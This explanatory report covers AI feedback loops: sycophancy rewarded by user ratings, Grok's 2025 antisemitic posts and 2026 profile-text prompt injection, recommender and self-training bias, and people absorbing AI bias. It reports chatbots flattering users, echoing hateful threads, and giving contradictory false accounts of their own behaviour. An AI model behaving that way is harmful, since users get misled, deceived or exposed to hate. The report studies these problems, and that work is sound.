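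Many people give no useful feedback because doing so is hard. *Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies four barriers, including verifiability. A person who cannot check whether an answer is correct can still tell whether it was pleasant, so the easiest ratings to give may be the least informative about accuracy. The paper also found that users gave more feedback, and more specific feedback, in a chatbot with a redesigned interface than in ordinary ChatGPT.

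Some users also like sycophancy when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10% of the online discussions it examined were positive about ChatGPT's flattery or related behaviour. One person, writing as a mental health professional, defended the chatbot's affirming style. Only about 1.3% of the discussions included a report that sycophancy had damaged the user's trust. People who post about a chatbot, like those who rate it, are not a random sample, but the finding suggests that a thumbs-up for flattery is not always a mistake.

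Raters may also share a political lean that the chatbot then picks up. Researchers tested this in a 2026 experiment with politically different audiences. A single malicious rater can also lastingly change a model's behaviour for all its users, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis*.

### What laboratories said about ratings in 2026

The most direct warning came from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. *Who's in Charge?* examines conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user let Claude make moral judgements or important personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a user's belief that people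 were persecuting them.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs; people who don't know that an answer misled them can't mark it down for doing so. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret.

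Sharma and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could create bad incentives. Their data do not prove that users preferred the risky answers, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. They also tested one of Anthropic's standard reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, selecting the replies it scored highest made such answers neither much more nor much less common.

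Risky conversations also became more common in the rated data over the year. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started giving ratings. They suggest that new models may change who uses Claude, who rates it and how people behave in conversation. If so, a company could give ratings the same weight when training two successive models and still train them on different people's tastes.

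Developers could instead keep the ratings and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. In the business-plan example with a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer's reward is 0.10 higher, so a penalty of 0.10 would return flattery to its original 20%. The researchers proved that the smallest effective penalty disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible, but they did not test it on a real model. The method also requires reliably detecting when a user is wrong and the response agrees with them, which is difficult because users often only imply what they believe.

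A company could also replace users' ratings with an AI judge that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this can also produce sycophancy. They had Claude write grading instructions for 20 values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the instructions for "social harmony", the judge was supposed to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and on an opposite set that played the value down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. The effect is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce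 it. Twenty values chosen at random gave mixed results.

None of these studies shows how much weight ratings carry in a current product. OpenAI has continued to say that it wants less flattery, and in October 2026 PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that the company was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models had changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never invented references. But three had become worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. Ratings may be partly responsible, but AI judges and stored profiles can push a model in the same direction.

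## Grok, 2025–2026: a chatbot that picks up bias from the posts it reads

On 8 July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic memes in public replies on the social network X. Its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, said the underlying language model had not changed and blamed instructions that had made Grok match the tone of the posts it was answering. About a year later, users got Grok to post false and violent statements about Musk by putting the text in their own profiles.

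In both episodes, the bias entered through Grok's context. They are harder to classify than the earlier cases because the posts Grok reads change from day to day. Grok is also a documented example of a chatbot's own output returning to it as input.

### How a thread can change the answers

People tag @grok on X to ask Grok a question, and it answers publicly. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 such requests from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% were replies in an existing thread. Grok therefore usually joins a conversation that somebody else started, and it has to read earlier posts to understand a question like "Is this true?".

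This could produce a feedback loop in three steps:

1. Grok reads hostile posts in a thread and takes on some of their tone or opinions.
2. Its reply becomes part of the thread. Users respond to it, and Grok may read it again when somebody next tags @grok there.
3. People quote the reply or post screenshots of it elsewhere, where Grok's search may find it while answering a stranger.

The first two steps affect one thread. The third can carry the change to people who never saw that thread.

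Copying alone would spread hostility without increasing it. As an invented example, suppose each post's hostility is rated from 0 to 10 and a chatbot always replies at the thread's average. A thread begins with a post at 2 and a troll's request at 6, so the chatbot replies at 4. If later users match the chatbot's tone, its replies stay at 4. If each user instead goes 2 points above the chatbot's last reply, its next replies are at 4.5, 4.8 and 5.1. In this example, hostility grows because users try to outdo the chatbot.

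Grok sometimes copies users' tone. In *@GrokSet* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, and three people then read them all. Few of these replies were unprompted. Some users had deliberately elicited them by telling Grok to play a foul-mouthed character. Others had been abusive, and Grok answered in the same style. One user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok, and got a correct explanation full of profanity.

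The flagged replies made up only 0.09% of the total, but Migliarini and colleagues call this a lower bound because X may have removed the worst posts before they collected the data. The true share could be much higher, since their data cover 8 July, yet the classifier found no attacks on anyone's identity in the whole collection. They also sampled about half as many conversations in July as in most other months.

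Most of Grok's replies are unlikely to influence other people. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample got 44 impressions, and Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer responses than human posts in the same conversation. But a few go viral, and a search tool might find a reply that hardly any human had read.

### The sixteen hours in July 2025

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), the company changed Grok's published system prompt over that holiday weekend. xAI now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided, as Fortune (2025) noted, that they were substantiated.

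A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when an update to another part of the software added old instructions that xAI no longer intended to use.

The best-known exchange of the next day began with a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg and made an antisemitic remark about the surname. CBS News reported that several users asked what it meant, and Grok replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in left-wing activism. Another user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok chose Hitler.

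Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Neo-Nazi accounts were already goading it, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Members of both houses of Congress later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

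xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the second change. It gave "increased abusive usage" as the reason. This suggests that the offensive replies had attracted more people who wanted to provoke them, as happened with Tay, although xAI published no figures on this.

xAI explained the behavior late that Friday in posts from Grok's account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of the technical part, and a Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces the statement almost in full. xAI wrote that the old code had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. After testing the added instructions, staff blamed three of them. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people. Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post.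 Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

xAI said these lines sometimes made Grok ignore its core values in order to engage the user. They also caused it to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread. The instruction about tone was particularly harmful because Grok gave priority to following earlier posts, however unpleasant, over responding responsibly or refusing. That is the first step of the loop, described by the company that ran the system.

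### Users, instructions or the model

Musk put more of the blame on provocation, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". According to Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, the historian Angus Johnston called the company's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified". Engadget also reported that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

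The Steinberg exchange doesn't fit either version neatly. A troll's post prompted it, and at least one later question invited an extreme answer. But by Czopek's account, the troll insulted dead children and didn't mention Jews. Grok can't have copied its antisemitism from that post, though it may have picked it up from other posts in the thread.

The evidence that the instructions were responsible is stronger. The problem became obvious within hours of the second change, and xAI says it reproduced the problem closely enough to identify the lines that caused it, deleted them, and then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered it to confirm that the fix worked. These are the right tests, but xAI published no results that others could examine.

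Independent tests show that xAI's instructions could shift Grok's opinions. The New York Times asked Grok political questions under successive versions of its system prompt, and The Decoder summarised the results. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The tests measured political lean, not antisemitism, so they can't explain the posts of 8 July, but they are a rare example of a deployed chatbot being asked the same questions before and after a known change.

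In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and users' posts about baseball could hardly have caused it. The episode helps to separate the effect of Grok's instructions from the effect of the posts it reads. If a bias comes only from the thread, it should appear mostly in threads that already contain it. In July, much of the hostility seems to have depended on who was talking to Grok.

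Grok's instructions and users probably caused the July episode together. The instructions determined how far Grok would follow the posts it read, and users supplied many of those posts. xAI bears more of the responsibility, because X has always had extremists and only xAI could decide whether its chatbot should imitate them.

The model's own role is the least clear. xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service using its models was affected. If so, a change in the weights did not trigger the episode. The model still had to be capable of writing those replies, and none of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok had been trained partly on X posts, which can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories. That training may have made a blunt, tone-matching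 chatbot more likely to turn antisemitic. To find out, someone would have to give the same instructions and threads to several companies' models and compare the replies.

### What outsiders could check

In May, after the "white genocide" replies, xAI had promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so reporters could read the changes made over the weekend. But the instructions xAI blamed for the July posts came from a different part of its software, so the published prompt did not include all the instructions Grok was following on 8 July.

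The public depends on xAI's account of when it added the old instructions, what they contained, and which of them mattered. Deleted posts survive mainly as screenshots, which over-represent the most shocking replies and often leave out what came before them. There is no public count of how many antisemitic replies followed a hostile post and how many did not, although that comparison would help settle the dispute between Musk and Johnston. xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so anyone who tested the chatbot later that week was testing a different model.

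The blogger Gruber (2025) repeated a report, relayed by Simon Willison, that the most expensive version of Grok 4 had measures to stop it from revealing its system prompt.

Grok's explanations of its own behavior were unreliable. On the evening of 8 July it attributed its posts to "an earlier model iteration", which conflicts with xAI's later statement that the model was not at fault. Gizmodo (2025) reported that when X briefly suspended Grok in August 2025, Grok gave at least three contradictory reasons. A language model has no special access to the causes of its earlier outputs. It writes a plausible explanation from its training and whatever it can find, including other people's guesses.

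### "MechaHitler" returns through search

Within days, Grok's July posts had affected the answers of its successor, Grok 4. Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's admission that these searches "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'".

This is a small but real example of the feedback loop. Grok's output in July led people to make and share a joke online, and Grok 4 later read that joke while answering a harmless question about a surname. Deleting the original posts did not prevent this, because the material Grok 4 found included what other people had written about them. The person asking did not need to be a troll or to have heard of the episode.

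Nothing suggests that the effect grew further. Showing amplification would require evidence that Grok 4's answers led to more such material, and that this material made the answer more common. xAI intervened before anyone could have measured this. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, xAI instructed the model to avoid searching and not to trust outside sources, even if the search results were about Grok. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

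xAI fixed a related problem at the same time. When users asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject and tried to agree. The new prompt told it to reason independently of the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Past Grok belongs on that list because a chatbot that looks up its own earlier opinions could keep repeating a mistake long after the cause had gone.

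These instructions are quick and easy to apply, but each deals with a kind of question that had already caused embarrassment. A user who asks about immigration or crime may still need Grok to read current posts, and xAI can't forbid that without removing much of the product's appeal. Grok's prompt included a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" for its habit of deferring to Musk (The Decoder, 2025), so xAI evidently didn't consider instructions alone a complete solution.

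### Text from user profiles, August 2026

In August 2026, users found that Grok would repeat text from their X profiles if they asked it to. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that some users used this to make Grok post a call for violence against Musk and a baseless accusation that he had committed a serious crime. The posts spread widely.

The method closely resembles the "repeat after me" command that trolls used on Tay. One difference is that the offensive words were in the profile, so a filter that checked only the user's request would have missed them. The company needed to check the finished reply or stop Grok from repeating profile text at all.

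*Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Grok's explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch". In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to read. That description is reasonable, although these users also openly asked for the repetition. Grok's explanations deserve little weight on their own, but this one matches the reports of what users did.

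Users elicited this accusation. There is no sign that Grok became more negative about Musk in general or that it made the accusation to people who hadn't prompted it to. If anything, its known bias had been in Musk's favour. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Futurism, describes an earlier period in which Grok praised Musk as a greater genius than Isaac Newton.

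### Whether the posts reach later versions of Grok

Neither episode is known to have changed Grok's weights, but both left text on X. xAI is allowed to train on public X posts, Grok's answers, profile text (which users exploited in August 2026), and records of how people engaged with posts. X says one purpose of this training is to keep Grok "politically unbiased."

In June 2025 Musk also asked for such material directly, inviting X users to post "divisive facts" for training Grok. He specified that these should be politically incorrect but true. Czopek found that the replies contained many false claims, including that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. People who answer such a request are hardly representative of X's users, who may already differ politically from the users of other chatbots. If xAI trained Grok on the replies without checking them, the beliefs of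 this self-selected group would have entered the model's weights.

xAI has not made public how much of this material it has used. The members of Congress who wrote to Musk asked what steps the company took to limit antisemitic content in its training data. In its statement on the July episode, xAI described fixes to instructions, testing and monitoring, but did not mention training.

Deleting Grok's posts would have kept them out of any data the company later collected from X, but any copies it had already made and other users' quotations would remain. Training on this material would not necessarily make a later model antisemitic. Much of what people wrote about "MechaHitler" was mockery or condemnation, so the model might learn mainly that the episode was a scandal. Mildly slanted answers posted under millions of threads are probably more worrying, because nobody complained about them or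 had a reason to delete them.

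## Recommenders and language models retrained on records of their own use

A recommender, software that chooses which videos, songs or news articles a person sees, can become more biased even if none of its users means harm. It trains on records of what people click, and they can click only on what it shows them, so the records partly reflect its own earlier choices. Language models can enter a similar loop when their outputs end up in the data used to train their successors.

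Most of the evidence comes from simulations and small experiments, where researchers can repeat the retraining as often as they like. Bias often grows in these tests, but sometimes it stays level or shrinks. The result depends largely on whether the system's outputs exaggerate the patterns in its training data, and on how much new data comes from sources other than the system's own use.

### How early clicks favour an item

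Suppose two songs are equally good, and one in ten people who are offered either song will play it. A music service offers each song to 20 people. By luck, song A gets three plays and song B gets one, so the service offers A to 900 of the next 1,000 people and B to the other 100. On average, this brings A another 90 plays and B another 10. A now has 93 plays and B has 11, so a system that measures popularity by counting plays would rate A more than eight times as popular as B.

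Dividing plays by offers mostly corrects the error, giving 10.1% for A and 9.2% for B. But this works only because the service kept offering B to some people. If the service had dropped B after the first trial, B's rate would have stayed at 5%, and no user could have corrected it.

Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that feedback loops can also be useful, because they help good items reach more people. It is hard to tell whether an item became popular because it was good or because the system recommended it.

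One review of remedies for these feedback loops included only studies that tested a remedy over repeated retraining. Of the 347 papers screened, 24 qualified, all but two of them about recommenders. Fourteen used only simulations, seven used only A/B tests on live users, and three used both. Of the ten studies with live users, only three measured fairness. The other seven measured performance, such as how often people clicked. The evidence on fairness over many rounds of retraining therefore comes mainly from simulated users, who behave as the researchers programmed them to.

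Repeated testing matters because some remedies work at first but fail after several rounds of retraining. Few studies do it. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used fixed data and never updated the model.

Even a live test of a remedy doesn't show how much bias the feedback loop adds. To measure that, a company would have to give some users a recommender that never trained on the results of its own recommendations, and compare those users with everyone else over months.

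### Can quality win in the end?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more hopeful argument. In his simplest model, users' response to an item depends partly on the item and partly on what the system predicted, because the system promotes items with high predictions:

average response = α × quality + β × last prediction.

The system then retrains, and this average response becomes its next prediction. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the system's own influence is nine times as strong as that of quality. In an example with invented minutes, one video would hold viewers for 10 minutes on its merits and another for 5, but the system starts by predicting 2 and 8. After one round it predicts 2.8 and 7.7. The better video's prediction overtakes the other's in the eighth round, and the predictions gradually approach 10 and 5.

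Quality determines where the predictions settle here because it pushes them in the same direction every round, whereas the system's influence only repeats its last prediction. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. If β is 1 or more, the predictions can grow without limit, but Hardt proves that a developer can still recover the correct ranking by shrinking or rescaling the predictions in each round.

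The proof assumes unlimited data and a system that never completely stops showing any kind of item, so it does not apply to Song B once the system has dropped it. "Quality" here means only the part of users' response that does not depend on the system. Retraining can therefore remove a bias that the loop created, but not one that users bring with them. If readers consistently prefer articles that disparage immigrants, retraining will settle on that preference.

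### Five types of feedback loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by what the system's decision affects.

| Type of loop | What the decision affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, so they stop using it and new recordings come mostly from native speakers |
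| Individual | The person | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The system's information about the person | A borrower gets a loan and repays it, which raises their credit score |
| Model | Which results enter the training data | A lender learns who repays only from people it lent to |
| Outcome | The result that the system was predicting | A lender charges a supposedly risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

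The two songs and a chatbot that trains on its own rated replies are both examples of a model loop. One product can contain several types of loop. For example, a chatbot that insults a group may also drive that group's members away, and then their ratings disappear from the data.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each type of feedback loop on a platform with 1,000 users and a single item to recommend. For the sampling loop, they gave each user a level of interest in the item between 0 and 1, averaging 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. The recommender showed the item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeded 0.5. Users who got no recommendation left, and a newcomer replaced each of them. A newcomer's chance of belonging to group 1 rose with that group's share of the platform.

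Group 2 started with 504 of the 1,000 users. After 10,000 steps it had 89, and its share then held steady. The members who remained were unusually interested in the item, so the platform had mostly satisfied users and no record of what those who left had wanted.

The single item probably mattered more than the rule about newcomers. With the spread of interest the researchers chose, only about 9% of group 2 had an interest above 0.5, compared with about 91% of group 1. Even if newcomers had come equally from both groups, roughly nine in ten of those who stayed would have belonged to group 1. A platform that also offered something to interest group 2 might have kept them.

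In the model loop simulation, predictions quickly became accurate for group 1 but remained poor for group 2 much longer, because the system learned only from people who received the recommendation. In the feature loop simulation, the system initially underestimated group 2's interest by 0.2, but new clicks had almost eliminated this bias after 50,000 steps.

### Why choosing the likeliest answer exaggerates a majority

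A recommender's training data still consists of things people did, but a generative model can produce training data itself. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) tested what happens when a developer trains later models on that output. They imagined a model that suggests tags for photos. Some people accept its tags and post the photos online, others write their own tags, and a developer later collects both to train the next model.

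Suppose the training data contains 1,000 photos of hospital staff, and nothing in the pictures shows who is a doctor. People have tagged 600 of them "nurse" and 400 "doctor". A model that always chooses the likeliest tag works as follows:

1. It estimates a 60% chance of "nurse" and a 40% chance of "doctor" for every photo.
2. It picks "nurse" every time, because 60% is more than 40%.
3. It tags 1,000 new photos, all "nurse", and the developer adds them to the data.
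4. The data now contains 1,600 "nurse" tags out of 2,000, or 80%. After another 1,000 photos the share is 87%, and after a third batch it is 90%.

Always choosing "nurse" is more accurate than choosing the tags at random in a 60/40 ratio, because it is right 60% of the time rather than 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). But random choice would keep the data at about 60% "nurse". Taori and Hashimoto give a similar example in which the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83% if the model always chooses the more common tag, and stays at 67% if it chooses at random in proportion to the data.

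Fresh data can limit the bias without removing it. If people tagged half of each new batch in the old 60/40 ratio and the model tagged the rest, the share of "nurse" tags in the data would level off at 80%. The model would still tag every photo "nurse", because that would still be the more likely answer.

The researchers call a training method "uniformly faithful" if the resulting model always has nearly the same bias as its training data. Let δ be the largest possible difference between the two. If each round adds *m* examples from people and *k* from the model, and δ does not grow as the data does, then

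total added bias ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*.

When the model produces 80% of the new examples, the limit is 5δ. So a model that stays within one percentage point of its training data never ends up more than five points from the original human data, however many times the developer retrains it. When the model produces 50% of the new examples, the limit is two points.

### What happened in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments

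One experiment used photos of people doing things such as cooking. The researchers picked activities in which the people were mostly women, and measured how often the model labelled the person female. Two others had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, finish sentences from the web using either sampling, which chooses among likely words partly by chance, or beam search, which looks for the most likely wording. The researchers measured how many of its texts were toxic. They also counted quotation marks, because the model's repetitive texts tended to be full of them.

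In all the results below, the model produced 80% of the new data in each round.

| What they measured | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled female | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Quotation marks per text, sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Toxic texts, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Toxic texts, sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |

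Sampling was more stable on both measures. The toxicity results also show that a loop can amplify a desirable deviation. The first model was less toxic than the human text, and the gap widened with beam search.

Most of the gender bias appeared before any feedback. The share of people labelled female rose by 20 points when the researchers trained the first model, and by another seven over 16 rounds of retraining. Having people label half of the new photos, instead of a fifth, lowered the final share only from 97% to 95%. For activities in which most people were men, the model's labels became more male, so an average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

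A fourth experiment was much more stable, even though its model also chose the most likely label. Half of the training images showed dogs, and the share the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points in 90 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto explain this by citing earlier research, which observed that when a classifier fits its training examples almost perfectly, its labels for ambiguous new images tend to follow the proportions in the training data, as if it had sampled them at random.

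They used this idea to stabilise GPT-2 with beam search by training it five times as long, until it had largely memorised its examples. This reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8 per text, but the writing became less coherent, and the rate at which the model reproduced training text rose from 11% to 25%.

These experiments recorded every output, but people usually choose which outputs to post. If they prefer biased replies, their choices can amplify a bias even when the model reproduces its training data perfectly.

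### Language models retrained on their own text

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, studied the effects of repeatedly training large language models on their own output, using logic expressions whose correctness a program can check. The models' answers remained correct but became less varied. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, argued that a model's mistakes and biases can become part of the ground truth used to train later models.

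Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes a test on political news in which GPT-2 leaned further right with every round of retraining. The researchers tried three remedies, including the kind of overfitting that had worked for Taori and Hashimoto, but none stopped the bias from growing.

The most detailed recent experiment, *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), also lets the mix of users change. In its setup, a model serves one group of users better than another. The group served worse then uses the model less, so it contributes less of the next training data. This setup combines a sampling loop with a model loop.

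In their news task, a model read the opening of a real article, wrote the next 200 words or so, and then trained on 5,000 of these continuations. The researchers repeated this three times. To simulate left-leaning readers drifting away, they cut the share of left-leaning articles from 40% to 22%. (One passage in the paper reverses the starting proportions, but the experiment's settings use 40%.) They then gave each model 1,000 new openings, half from each side, and a classifier judged the political lean of the continuations. An unbiased model should have scored about 50%.

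The table gives the share of right-leaning continuations from Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Each time the researchers trained on new data, they started from the latest model in half of the tests and from the original model in the other half.

| Training data and starting point | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own text, latest model | 56% | 63% | 68% | 71% |
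| Real articles, latest model | 56% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Model's own text, original model | 56% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Real articles, original model | 56% | 56% | 57% | 61% |

The score rose a little even with real articles, as expected with fewer left-leaning examples. The model's own text added about 12 points when the researchers kept updating the latest model, but only about four when they restarted from the original model. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points in both cases, so a company that looked only at such tests could easily have missed the political change.

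The bias grew even though the researchers generated the training text by sampling. The scores may overstate that growth, because the researchers measured bias by having the model write the most likely continuation instead of sampling, which can exaggerate a majority.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the changing audience speeds up the growth of this kind of bias, but their test on an older model, Llama 2, gives reason to doubt this. The score rose from 58% to 74% when left-leaning articles became rarer. It rose to 75% when their share stayed the same and the model received new openings each time, and to 71% when the model reused the same openings. In this test, the new openings seem to have mattered more than the shrinking audience.

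A second task measured whether models favoured creative or factual writing. As the share of creative examples fell from 20% to zero, the models' preference for non-creative writing grew.

### When a gap shrinks because everyone gets worse results

The third task was mathematics, with easy and hard problems standing for two groups of users. Bias here was the difference in accuracy between the groups. It shrank because the models were getting worse at mathematics in general, which reduced their advantage on the easy problems, so neither group benefited.

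Something similar happened in an experiment on gender and jobs. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model with half a billion weights on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. The model then generated its own biographies and trained on those for five rounds. The researchers tested it by having it choose between two professions for biographies written by people, and scored the gap between men and women in how well it recognised the right profession.

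When each new biography began with the opening words of a real one, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The gap moved further in women's favour for nurses and further in men's favour for professors. The model's perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for it to predict, fell from 16.1 to 10.6, which is an improvement. Proskurina and colleagues take this as a sign that bias can grow while a model appears to be getting better.

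Perplexity improved even as the model got worse, but the paper measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the generated biographies were easier to predict. A test of general knowledge did reveal the damage, with the model's score falling from 42% to 32%. The bias appeared earlier, since the gender gap had already grown to 15.8 after the first round, when general knowledge had hardly changed.

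In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The gender gap rose to 18.8 in two rounds and then fell to 13.5. By then, the model chose the right profession 72% of the time, down from 80%, and its general knowledge had fallen to about the level of guessing. When the researchers restarted from an earlier model each time, it stayed more accurate but the gap ended at 18.9, so a company that tracked only the gap would have preferred the less accurate model.

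### What fresh data and selection changed

In theory, even a little fresh data in each round should be enough to bring a model into line with human text eventually. Hardt extends his argument to language models that train on a mixture of new human text and their own output. If a fifth of each round's data is fresh, every round removes a fifth of the difference between the model and the human text, so the difference halves in just over three rounds. If the developer also keeps all the old data, the difference shrinks much more slowly. When a fifth of each addition is fresh, the total number of rounds has to grow about 32-fold for the difference to halve.

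In experiments by Briesch and colleagues, fresh data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. Wang and colleagues kept all earlier data, including the original real articles, and the political bias still grew, only more slowly. In the creative writing task, however, the same method kept the bias close to its level with real data.

These results don't refute the theory. Keeping the original articles adds no fresh text, so Hardt's proof doesn't imply that it would improve the results. He also assumes that a model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly, which small models trained on a few thousand examples don't do.

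For political news, Wang and colleagues reduced political bias more by carefully selecting the training text than by any other method they tried. For each opening, they generated at least four continuations and favoured those that were fluent and close to what the journalist had written. They also took more text from the group that was losing ground. But this method needs a human-written answer to compare with, which a chatbot company doesn't have for most of its users' questions.

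A preliminary test used a different kind of training, direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of responses and teaches it to favour the better one. The better response was the more fluent one, regardless of its politics. Over three rounds, the right-leaning share fell from 63% to 61% and the text became more fluent. This suggests that self-training need not amplify a political bias if the selection rule doesn't reward it.

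Mixing in another model's text gave a less clear result. When half of the generated text came from a second model, the right-leaning share still rose from 62% to 72%. When the first model supplied only a fifth of the generated text, the share rose from 60% to 70% in the first round and then fell to 67%. The second model may have had its own political lean.

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) tested adding copies of generated texts with the genders swapped. This cut bias in later tasks by 91% on average, although bias increased on a measure based on similarity of meaning. Swapping genders is fairly easy, but rewriting a political article with the opposite slant is harder.

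In a real product, users do much of the selecting of outputs for retraining, through what they keep, share or approve. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites work by Wei and Zhang showing that noisy or manipulated selection can steer repeated retraining away from what users actually want. The paper also models users whose preferences change in response to the outputs they see. Fresh human data would then be a weaker safeguard, because the model would already have influenced the people who supply it.

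## Experiments on whether biased AI makes its users more biased

People who work with a biased AI system often pick up some of its bias, and in some experiments they kept it after the researchers switched the system off. If those people then supply data for the next model, they can strengthen the feedback loop.

In the earlier example of a chatbot trained on approved responses, users' tastes stayed fixed, and the biased share rose from 10% to 27% in three rounds. If using the chatbot made users favor biased responses more, the share would rise further. It would reach 37% if biased responses were 1.5 times as likely as others to earn a thumbs-up in the first round, 1.75 times as likely in the second and twice as likely in the third. Psychologists don't need access to any company's training data to test whether people change in this way.

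### A slight bias in judging faces

The most detailed evidence comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a set of experiments with 1,401 participants published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The main experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
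2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as more sad.
3. Fifty new people did the task, first alone and then with the network. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs.

When the network disagreed with them, people in the third stage changed their answer 33% of the time. More importantly, their first answers also shifted toward the network's bias. Working alone, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 trials with the network, they gave that as their first answer 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's choice for that set, so they had learned to judge faces more as the network did and were not just copying it.

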